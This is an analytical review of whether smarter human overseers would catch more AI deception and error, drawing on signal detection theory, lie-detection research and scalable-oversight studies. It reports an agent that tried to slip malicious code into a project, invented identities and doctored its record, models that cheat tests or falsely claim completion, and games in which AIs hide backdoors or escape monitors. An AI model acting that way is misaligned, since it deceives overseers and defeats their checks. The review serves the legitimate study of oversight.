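# Would smarter human overseers catch more AI deception and error?

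## The question and the terms needed to test it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. An overseer is a person who checks what the system produces and does, and who can reject its work or raise an alarm. If a laboratory or regulator could staff its oversight with much more able people, by hiring differently or, some day, by enhancing its current staff, would they find more of the system's faults?

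Intuitively, smarter overseers would catch more AI deception and error. Testing this takes care because "smarter" can mean several things, and a person can find more faults simply by flagging more outputs, faulty or not.

### What overseers do, and what they look for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the overseer's job in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. In 2026 that means reading a model's answers and written reasoning, reviewing code, checking the logs of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) and judging which research results to believe.

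Machines now do part of the checking too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Engineers direct and review the work, and an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes. Other firms may rely on machines more. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so it may somewhat exaggerate how overstretched human reviewers are.

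Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and estimated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. The engineers who wrote that code, whom Anthropic ranks among the best in the world at building such systems, had missed those bugs. But the estimate doesn't show whether their ability helped, because it doesn't include how many bugs they did catch or how many weaker engineers would have missed.

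Overseers look for errors and deception. An error is a plain failure, and *AI Deception* (2025) counts as errors the fabrications that a model produces when it lacks information or meets a case unlike its training data. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, a model that makes a false statement can simply be mistaken, so deception requires at least that the model believe one thing and state the opposite. The scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are stricter. They exclude miscalculations and misread options, and they do not accept a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer as sufficient evidence of deception, since a typo or a mix-up of labels could explain it.

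In practice, deception differs from error for an overseer because a deceptive system tries to hide the fault. An error occurs where the system's competence runs out, and it often leaves a cue, an observable feature that gives some information about whether the item is flawed, such as a reference to a source that can't be found. A deceptive system can place the fault where the overseer is least likely to look, and it can tamper with the cues. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with open internet access, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code.

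The line between deception and error is sometimes blurry. *AI Deception* mentions fabricated references that look insightful and win users' approval. This can happen without anyone intending it, but if training rewards that approval, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Some ordinary errors may therefore be nearly as hard to catch as lies.

### Four meanings of "smarter"

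"Smarter" overseers could mean overseers with higher general cognitive ability, which is roughly what IQ tests measure. People who do well on vocabulary questions also tend to do well on number series and spatial puzzles, and general cognitive ability is what these tests have in common. A core part of it is fluid intelligence, which *Elucidating the Functional Relationship Between Working Memory Capacity and Psychometric Intelligence* describes as the ability to think logically and solve novel problems, independently of acquired knowledge.

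Working memory capacity is a narrower term for how much a person can hold in mind and process at once. A code reviewer uses it to remember the assumptions of one function while reading another. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, gave 270 people several kinds of working memory task and found a very strong relation between the capacity underlying the tasks and fluid intelligence. Ordinary test scores are more weakly correlated. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* cites a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.48, so the two sets of scores share about 23% of their variation. An employer who selected people with a working memory test would get people who were more intelligent on average, but with many exceptions.

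Domain expertise is the knowledge and skill that people gain by training and practice in one field. A tax lawyer of ordinary intelligence may spot a misquoted rule that a brilliant physicist would miss. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseers are typically domain experts or people trained in how AI systems fail. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found that Claude did more work per instruction when the user had more domain expertise. That finding doesn't show whether the experts also caught more of Claude's mistakes.

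Finally, "smarter" can mean a habit of careful thought. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that good oversight needs slow, deliberate reasoning, but that a stream of routine approvals pulls people towards fast, automatic judgement. They cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's stated plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Those developers presumably knew that an agent's actions can differ from its plan, but their expertise did not make them check. This is a position paper based on other people's studies, however, and it does not test whether habitually careful people catch more deception and error.

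Whether a fault gets caught also depends on effort and willingness to raise an alarm, neither of which is a form of intelligence. Gaube and colleagues list willingness, authority and skill among the conditions for intervening, and they tie willingness to tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. An overseer who sees a flaw and lets it pass will usually look the same in the records as one who never saw it.

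### Catching more and flagging more

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. Psychologists first applied signal detection theory to perception, such as judging whether a tone had sounded. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its later uses. In oversight, each item arouses some degree of suspicion. Flawed items arouse more on average, but they overlap with good ones because some good work looks odd and some flawed work looks fine. The overseer flags every item that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the decision threshold.

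Two proportions then describe the result. The hit rate is the share of flawed or deceptive items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound or honest items that the overseer wrongly flags. A lower threshold raises both. To raise the hit rate and cut false alarms at the same time, an overseer has to tell the two groups apart better. This is discrimination, or d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the average suspicion that flawed and sound items arouse, in standard deviations:

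d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on the normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell good items from bad. A checker with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d′ of 2.56, according to the table in MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*.

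Take three imaginary overseers who each review the same 1,000 items, of which 50 have a flaw.

| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Flawed items caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| C | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 30 of 50 | 209 of 950 |

For A, d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03. B catches ten more flawed items than A without raising more false alarms, which takes better discrimination. C also catches ten more but raises 114 more false alarms, and its d′ is the same as A's. A could match C by following an instruction to be more suspicious. Of the items B flags, 24% are flawed, compared with about 13% of those C flags. A laboratory that counted only catches would rate B and C equally, although only B's record would be a reason to look for better overseers.

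C may still be the right overseer. If a missed fault could do great harm and a false alarm wastes an hour, a low threshold is worth the extra false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who disagreed about the same X-rays partly because they had different thresholds. The remedy was to have them read every image with a low threshold and then reread the positive ones with a high one. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold rises. The remedies based on that diagnosis would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at telling good items from bad.

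d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for flawed and sound items, and a study that collects only yes-or-no answers cannot check this. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread especially doubtful. A worse problem arises when a study includes no sound items, or when reviewers comment freely on a long document and nobody scores their mistaken complaints. Such a study yields only a hit rate, so B and C look identical. A reviewer can also reject a flawed item by luck, without having found the flaw. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI models in the overseer's role, guards against this by recording whether the stated reason for a rejection names the requirement that the item violated. The same check would be useful with people.

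### What a correlation with ability would show

Researchers often express the relationship between ability and detection as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that IQ correlated at 0.40 with d′ in the general population. A person with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the average of 100, would then be, on average, 0.40 standard deviations above average in d′. IQ would account for 16% (0.40 squared) of the variation in d′ between people, and the other 84% would come from expertise, effort, habits and measurement noise. The noise can be large when a test has few planted errors, which are flaws that researchers insert so that they know what there is to find. A test with only four measures each person's skill badly, which pulls the correlation towards zero.

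A correlation of 0.40 would not establish that intelligence itself improves detection. Brighter people tend to get more schooling and more demanding jobs, so expertise could explain some of the correlation. If the researchers had used the hit rate instead of d′, some of it could also reflect a lower threshold for flagging a problem.

The size of a correlation also depends on who took part. Laboratories, journals and software firms select their staff for ability, through tests and interviews or indirectly through degrees. Studies of such people suffer from range restriction: the participants differ so little in ability that ability can explain little of the difference in their results, even if every IQ point matters as much as ever. When the selection is on ability itself and the underlying relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the selected group is

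r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of ability in the selected group divided by that in the whole population. Start again from 0.40. In the top half of the population u is about 0.60 and the correlation drops to 0.25. In the top tenth, with IQs of about 119 and up, u is about 0.41 and the correlation is 0.18. The expected gain per IQ point is the same throughout. But a study needs only about 47 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 at the usual 5% significance level, and around 240 for one of 0.18. Forty professional reviewers among whom IQ seems not to matter are therefore weak evidence that it doesn't.

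Range restriction does not necessarily explain every small correlation. The correction formula assumes that extra ability keeps improving performance at the same rate. If the benefit levels off above, say, an IQ of 120, then the small correlation among professionals is accurate, and a laboratory that already hires from that group would gain little by hiring people with higher scores. Small studies of selected people can rarely show whether the benefit has levelled off or range restriction has hidden it. Selection can also mislead when an employer hires people for being either very bright or very experienced. The brightest staff then tend to have less experience, which can mask the effect of their intelligence.

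Each existing kind of study answers part of the question. Lie-detection experiments include known lies and known truths, so they can measure both rates, but the liars are people. Correlational studies measure intelligence or expertise directly but don't establish cause. Experiments with errors planted in code and research papers resemble a reviewer's real work, though usually no one defends the errors. Experiments in which people judge AI output use the relevant material and can show automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), but they bear on intelligence only if the judges' intelligence has been measured. Case reports cover real concealment but omit every fault that nobody found, so they can't provide a hit rate. Trials that raise people's ability and then measure how well they detect deception and error would be the most direct test of cause.

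## Theories of when ability helps detection

An overseer can find a fault only if it produces observable cues. How much ability helps should therefore depend first on how informative those cues are, and then on whether people can learn to read them.

### How much the cues can tell

In the 1950s the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people judge things they can't observe directly. The Brunswik Society (2025) explains it with weather forecasting, where a forecaster has only imperfect cues such as today's temperature and rainfall. An overseer judging whether a research report is sound also has only imperfect cues, such as whether the references exist and whether the totals add up.

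Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematics. One linear equation predicts the truth from the cues, and another predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. If the errors of the two equations are unrelated, then

accuracy = Re × G × Rs

Accuracy here is the correlation between the judgements and the truth. Re is how well the cues predict the truth under the best possible weighting. G is how closely the person's weighting matches that best weighting, and Rs is how consistently the person applies their own weighting. A more able overseer may have a higher G and Rs, but Re depends on the task.

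Take three imaginary overseers who judge reports with strong cues (Re = 0.80) and reports with weak ones (Re = 0.20).

| Overseer | G | Rs | Accuracy, strong cues | Accuracy, weak cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Very able | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Replacing the ordinary overseer with the very able one raises accuracy by 0.21 where the cues are strong but by only 0.05 where they are weak. With weak cues, even the perfect overseer is much less accurate than the ordinary one is with strong cues. Lies between people seem to be a weak-cue case, because Hartwig and Bond (2011) attribute people's poor accuracy mainly to a lack of valid cues in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*.

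Many other tasks leave more room for good judges. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 task environments in 78 papers. On average, the predictability of the tasks from the cues (Re) was 0.79, the match between people's weighting of the cues and the best weighting (G) was 0.81, and people's consistency (Rs) was 0.80. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and weighting the same cues perfectly and consistently would have raised it to about 0.79. People matched the best weighting less well in tasks with more than three cues (a G of 0.71, against 0.88 in simpler tasks), which suggests that ability may matter most when there are many cues to weigh. But few of the papers reported results for individuals, so the analysis can't show whether brighter people did better. After adjusting for how predictable the tasks were, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate.

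The equation treats the cues as fixed, but an overseer can produce new ones, and so raise Re, by running the code, opening the cited papers or asking the model to solve the problem another way. In the tasks with more than three cues, accuracy averaged 0.62 where people had to work out the cues themselves and 0.46 where researchers supplied them. These were different tasks, so the searching may not explain the difference. But a clever overseer may think of a test that nobody else would have tried. A deceptive system can tamper with the cues, as the agent in AISI's July 2026 incident did when it edited its earlier activity. The lens model therefore predicts that ability helps unless the overseer can neither see good cues nor create them.

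### Whether overseers can learn the cues

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had documented errors of intuition and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often good. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) reports that researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

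Neonatal intensive care seems to meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. Long-range political forecasting fails the regularity condition. In Philip Tetlock's study, highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Overseeing AI only partly meets the conditions. A reviewer who approves code with an ordinary bug may hear about it within hours, when a test fails or a user complains, but a security hole can go unnoticed for years. A successful deception usually produces no feedback, because the overseer goes on believing that the item was fine. The cues may also soon stop being valid, because developers replace their models every few months and a sign that revealed one model's errors may be useless with the next.

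People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environments" for settings where this happens. They describe an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. The physician didn't wash between patients, so the checks spread the disease and made the hunches come true. An overseer who only glances at outputs before approving them, and hears of no problems, might similarly conclude that a glance is enough.

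People can be skilled at some tasks within their profession and not at others. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker with signs of fraud. Human overseers of AI seem likely to show the same split, being skilled at finding errors but much less skilled at finding deception.

A laboratory could supply some of the missing feedback by planting errors and then telling overseers which ones they had missed. Explaining the cues would probably help too. In the learning studies that Karelaia and Hogarth analysed, people improved more when researchers told them how the cues related to the outcome, and there was no evidence that learning the outcome alone helped. But those studies averaged only about 100 practice trials, and people may learn more from outcomes over years of work.

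Kahneman and Klein also give talent a role. Under good conditions, some people learn faster than others, and not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. Their account therefore predicts that where feedback is good, able overseers will become better than others with practice, although an experienced person of average ability may well outperform a brilliant newcomer. Neither talent nor experience makes intuition trustworthy where feedback is poor, but an overseer with high fluid intelligence can still reason through a problem deliberately. If a model's faults are new to everyone, general ability could matter more than experience, provided the faults leave cues.

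### How knowledge can replace capacity

Experience also changes how much a person can think about at once. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate by William Chase and Herbert Simon that chess masters recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Psychologists call a familiar pattern like this a chunk, because a person can hold it in mind as a single unit.

Suppose a code reviewer can hold four things in mind at once. An experienced programmer sees a 12-line routine for retrying a failed network request as one thing, a retry loop, and has room for three more routines. A beginner may see 12 separate lines, and would lose track halfway through even with an exceptional working memory that could hold six things.

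Knowledge should therefore make up for limited working memory when the fault involves patterns the reviewer knows. Working memory should matter more for a delocalized defect, which the reviewer can see only by considering several parts of the code together, and it should matter most when those parts are unfamiliar. Code review experiments can test this by measuring reviewers' working memory.

Familiar patterns can also mislead. Some of the cues that the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with long experience of adult patients might have misread them. Reviewers whose experience is with human work could misjudge AI output in the same way. Polished prose or tidy code is some evidence that a human author took care, but a language model can produce both even when the content is wrong.

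### Is checking easier than producing?

An overseer might need much less ability than the system, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a study of how models score answers, uses the example of Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. A network of 20 points can have about 60 million billion of these trips. To check a proposed one, a person only has to confirm that it includes every point and that its 20 links exist. Unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, no method finds such trips quickly in all cases. Something similar holds for facts, since remembering a name differs from picking it out of a list, as *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes.

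Where checking is this easy, overseers need only modest ability, and more would add little. Some evidence from advanced mathematics points the same way. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three AI models check the steps of their own solutions, and the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. But this doesn't show much skill at checking, because a model that approved every step would score exactly as well at checking as at solving, and one that rejected every step would score better wherever most of the steps were wrong.

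Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that when a question has many acceptable answers, producing one can be easier than telling borderline right answers from wrong ones. For example, a programmer who wants a secure program can choose a simple design, but a reviewer has to check every part of whatever design they are given for security holes.

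Many tasks have no exact test, so the checker can only judge quality approximately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that selecting outputs this way raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct. Even an exact test may cover only part of what matters. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) proves, in a formal model of mathematical discovery, that a perfect proof checker can replace false outputs with trivial ones but does not identify which theorems are valuable.

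Even very able people often fail to make an easy check. Kahneman and Klein discuss a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is that the ball costs 10 cents, but a few seconds of checking would show that the total would then be $1.20. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got the puzzle wrong, compared with about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. This fits the idea that ability helps, although the universities' students may differ in other ways.

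### The gap between overseer and system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the abilities of both sides. They used games played only by AI models, in which one side, the Guard, tried to keep control or find the truth, and the other, the Houdini, tried to get past it. They took each model's general ability from its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and then worked out its skill in each role of each game. Both scores are Elo ratings, as used in chess.

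In their model, skill at a game depends on general ability, g, as follows:

- Up to a minimum, g₁, skill stays at a floor.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill = floor + α(g − g₁).
- From g₂ upwards, skill stays at a ceiling.

The slope α is how many points of skill a player gains per point of general ability. Engels and colleagues first tried the model on a simple counting game in which players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest AI models played badly. Results then improved with general ability until the AI models found the winning strategy, which is to land on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, and levelled off after that.

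The chance that the Guard wins depends on the difference between the two players' skill at the game:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the Guard's skill and E_H is the Houdini's. The table shows the formula's results for a Guard who gains 100 points of skill.

| Guard's starting position | Chance of winning | After gaining 100 points | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
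| 400 points ahead | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 |
| Level | 50.0% | 64.0% | 14.0 |
| 400 points behind | 9.1% | 15.1% | 6.0 |
| 800 points behind | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.8 |

The extra 100 points of skill multiply the Guard's odds of winning by 1.78 in every row, but they change the outcome most often when the two sides are closely matched. A Guard who is 800 points behind would rarely win even with the extra skill. The 100 points measure skill at the game, and if α is 0.5, the Guard needs 200 more points of general ability to gain them.

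Engels and colleagues fitted such lines for four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly trying to eliminate them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a player called the Houdini hides a harmful behaviour in a program, and another called the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company, and a monitor tries to stop it.

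| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Nested success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees an even stronger one. The 400 points are the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the last Houdini. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply, and two steps with a 70% chance each would give 49%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance, and a single step was one of the options, so in their model a lone Guard facing the last Houdini directly could do no better than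 these figures. Even the result for Debate is poor, because a judge tossing a coin would be right half the time.

The 400-point figures are extrapolations, since the models in the study differed by at most 274 points. They also rest on the assumption that skill has no ceiling. Backdoor Code most resembles the work of today's overseers, and Guards gained little from greater ability in that game. But the game is a doubtful measure of detection. More capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, and those backdoors were no harder to spot than the working backdoors of weaker models. The game as described also includes no clean programs, so a Guard that flagged everything would never miss a backdoor or be penalized for a false alarm.

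These results don't directly apply to people, because there is no known way to convert IQ points into Chatbot Arena points and the Houdinis were instructed to deceive. The general pattern may still hold. Choosing the brightest overseers would hardly change the result if people differ little in ability compared with the gap between people and a future system, but it could matter a great deal if that gap is small.

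### Errors that survive review

The kind of task may matter as well as the size of the gap. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that this could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the work, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another, has no clear standard of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

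Part of their argument is that AI errors may not resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. If such errors are common, experience with human mistakes will help reviewers less. But an error's strangeness can help reviewers notice it, and a reviewer who has heard of this mistake can easily look for it. The argument is stronger for subtler leaks, through channels reviewers wouldn't think to inspect.

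Bowkis and colleagues also expect training to increase the share of errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. Training on the reviewers' approval then removes 60 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. Reviewers now catch 20 of the remaining 40, so the share they catch falls from 80% to 50% even though the work has improved. The number of hidden errors stays at 20. It would grow only if training also created new ones, which could happen where a convincing wrong answer is easier to produce than a correct one.

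The evidence for this step is thin. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those figures show that models cheat or make false claims on hard tasks, but not that reviewers fail to notice. The researchers concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, and they don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones.

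Agents may also share errors, because those with the same weights and training data tend to go wrong together. If ten papers each support a model's safety and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. How much real AI research overlaps in this way is an open question. Where it does, a single insight matters more, because an overseer who spots the bad assumption has found the flaw in all ten papers. Adding reviewers helps less if they share blind spots.

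Science usually corrects shared errors by testing ideas against the world. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Their considerable ability alone did not expose the mistake, and they abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on the same process, because releasing a dangerous model to see what happens could be catastrophic. This is the most serious form of the lack of feedback that Kahneman and Klein warn about. The problem applies less to research on weaker models, where people can survive mistakes and learn from them.

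Bowkis and colleagues consider selecting and training better judges, but think this probably won't be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They suggest experiments that could help settle the question, such as having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

Their account of training still allows for more able overseers to help, however. Errors survive training when the people whose approval shaped the model miss them. A more able overseer, or one with different knowledge, might still catch those errors. This advantage would shrink if the laboratory then trained the model on that overseer's verdicts, because more and more of the surviving errors would be ones the overseer also misses. A laboratory that found unusually good overseers would therefore have a reason to keep some of their verdicts out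 of training.

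## Experiments on lie detection

Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments that test whether they can tell lies from truths. In a few of these experiments, researchers also tested the participants' intelligence. But participants usually see the liars only briefly and can't question them.

### The standard experiment

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people called senders to make true and false statements, for example about their opinions or something they have just seen. Other people, called judges, watch or listen to recordings and decide whether each statement is a lie. Usually half the statements are lies, so a judge who guessed at random would be right about 50% of the time.

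*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 senders. It left out studies in which the judges had special training, used a device such as a polygraph or already knew the sender. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

This is a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, which gives a d′ of only 0.20. If such a judge assessed 1,000 statements of which 50 were lies, they would catch about 24 lies and wrongly flag about 370 truths, so only 6% of the statements they flagged would be lies.

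Bond and DePaulo point out that the average judge reliably does better than guessing. The gap between average accuracy and chance is about 0.40 of the standard deviation between judges, slightly larger than the typical effect in social psychology. But when judges differ little from one another, even a tiny advantage over chance looks substantial on this scale, and an overseer with a d′ of 0.20 would still be of little use.

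Some critics argue that laboratory lies are too trivial to be informative, since the experimenter has approved them and nobody suffers if they fail. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, answer that most everyday lies are also minor. They cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which smiling was the only cue that depended on whether the experimenter had approved the lie. Higher stakes don't solve the problem of telling lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo found that senders look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and a nervous truth-teller can look deceptive too.

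### How much judges differ

A group with a few excellent judges and many poor ones could average 54%, and a laboratory could try to recruit the excellent ones. Bond and DePaulo (2008), in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*, looked for differences in ability between judges in 247 samples.

The main difficulty is luck. Suppose everyone has exactly the same 54% chance of judging a statement correctly, and each person judges 20 statements. Their scores will still have a standard deviation of

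√(0.54 × 0.46 / 20) = 0.111

or about 11 percentage points. Around 5% of these identical judges would get at least 15 of the 20 right and look gifted.

Luck matters less in longer tests, and Bond and DePaulo used this fact to separate it from ability. They fitted the equation

s = a + b/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the judges' scores, in percentage points, and n is the number of statements that each judge assessed. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so a is the spread that would remain in an endlessly long test. They estimated that a is 0.80 and b is 45.75. With 20 judgements, the equation gives 0.80 + 10.23, or about 11.0 points, and nearly all of that is luck. If ability really has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a judge who is better than 98% of people would still be right less than 56% of the time.

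The best judges scored 75.7%, slightly below the 76.4% expected for the top scores if judges had differed only in luck. Judges differed more in credulity (how often they believe a sender regardless of the truth), with a standard deviation of 5.1 points after correction for luck. In signal detection terms, people differ more in their decision thresholds than in their discrimination.

Senders also differ from one another more than judges differ in ability. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) lists two estimates of how consistent each characteristic is, both taken from the 2008 analysis. A value of 0 means the scores are pure noise, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

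| Characteristic | Coefficient alpha | Spearman-Brown coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's ability to tell lies from truths | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Judge's credulity | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Sender's detectability (how often judges are right about them) | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Sender's credibility (how often judges believe them) | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Judges' accuracy on truths was almost unrelated to their accuracy on lies, with a correlation of −0.09. A skilled judge should do well on both, whereas a trusting judge gets more truths right and more lies wrong.

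Credibility matters outside the laboratory too. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review of research on high-stakes deception, cites a finding that psychopathic offenders were more than twice as likely as other offenders to get parole after an interview, even though they lie a great deal and often reoffend.

The estimate of 0.8 points is probably too low, however. Pigott and Wu (2008), in *Methodological issues in meta-analyzing standard deviations*, questioned the statistics. One issue is that the equation adds standard deviations. If ability and luck are independent, it is their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) that add:

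s² = A² + B²/n

Here A is the true spread in ability and B is the noise in a single judgement. If A were 3 points and B were 47.5, scores would have a standard deviation of 15.3 points in a test of 10 statements and 8.1 points in a test of 40. Fitting Bond and DePaulo's equation to those two results would give a = 0.86 and b = 45.7, very close to the published estimates. A true spread of about 3 points could therefore look like a spread of 0.8, although the exact figure depends on how long the tests were.

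The consistency estimates also suggest a larger spread in ability. If stable differences account for 13% to 22% of the variance in scores on a 20-statement test, the true standard deviation of ability is 4 or 5 percentage points. The same reasoning would also raise the estimated spreads for credulity and for senders, so ability would probably still vary least.

Even a spread of 5 points is modest. A judge better than 98% of people would be right about 64% of the time, and would be hard to identify because the noise in a 20-statement test is more than twice as large as that spread.

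### Exceptional lie-catchers

Maureen O'Sullivan, a psychologist who studied unusually good lie-catchers, objected to the 2008 analysis for a different reason. She thought that a few people have exceptional ability and that a summary of many studies can hide them. She and Paul Ekman, known for research on facial expressions, had tested thousands of people and called the most successful ones "wizards".

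*Psychological Bulletin* published Bond and DePaulo's original analysis and their reply to O'Sullivan and to Pigott and Wu in the same issue. In Scientific American's *Airport security*, Charles Bond compares the wizards to lottery winners, since someone always wins if enough people play. Ekman called this a "ridiculous quibble" because the wizards had done well on three different tests.

Requiring people to pass three tests rules out most of those who do well by luck. Suppose that 5,000 people, each with the ordinary 54% chance of judging a statement correctly, take a test with 10 statements. About 100 of them would get at least nine right by luck. If those 100 took a second test, about nine would get at least eight right, and about one of the nine would do so again on a third test. So luck could easily explain a few people who passed two tests, or a single person who passed all three, but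 it couldn't explain dozens who passed all three. Whether luck can explain a result therefore depends on how many people started, how strict the pass marks were and whether everyone had to pass every test.

Retesting people who did well is a better way to tell skill from luck. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law enforcement staff recorded statements by paroled felons, then retested the best performers. Two correctional officers were more than 80% accurate in the first test and about 90% accurate in the second. Luck would not normally produce such high scores twice. But both officers worked with offenders and may have learned how offenders talk, so their scores don't show that they would be good at catching other liars.

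Ekman and colleagues also reported that some professional groups did better than chance. Charles Bond criticized two of their publications, alleging incompetence in one and suppression of data in the other. In *Scoring and reporting*, they rejected the charges, which they said rested mainly on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript. *The truth about lies* accepts that some groups and individuals may beat chance, but describes the usual pattern as mediocre accuracy, sometimes combined with inflated confidence. So exceptional lie-catchers may well exist, but they are rare, and an organization could not find them by asking people how good they are.

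### Education, experience and intelligence

Police officers, judges and psychologists, who assess people's honesty for a living, were no more accurate than students at detecting lies in Aamodt and Custer's (2006) meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 participants. Accuracy also had no significant relation to age, experience, education, gender or confidence. Bond and DePaulo (2006) likewise found almost no difference between professionals and other people (−0.02 standard deviations).

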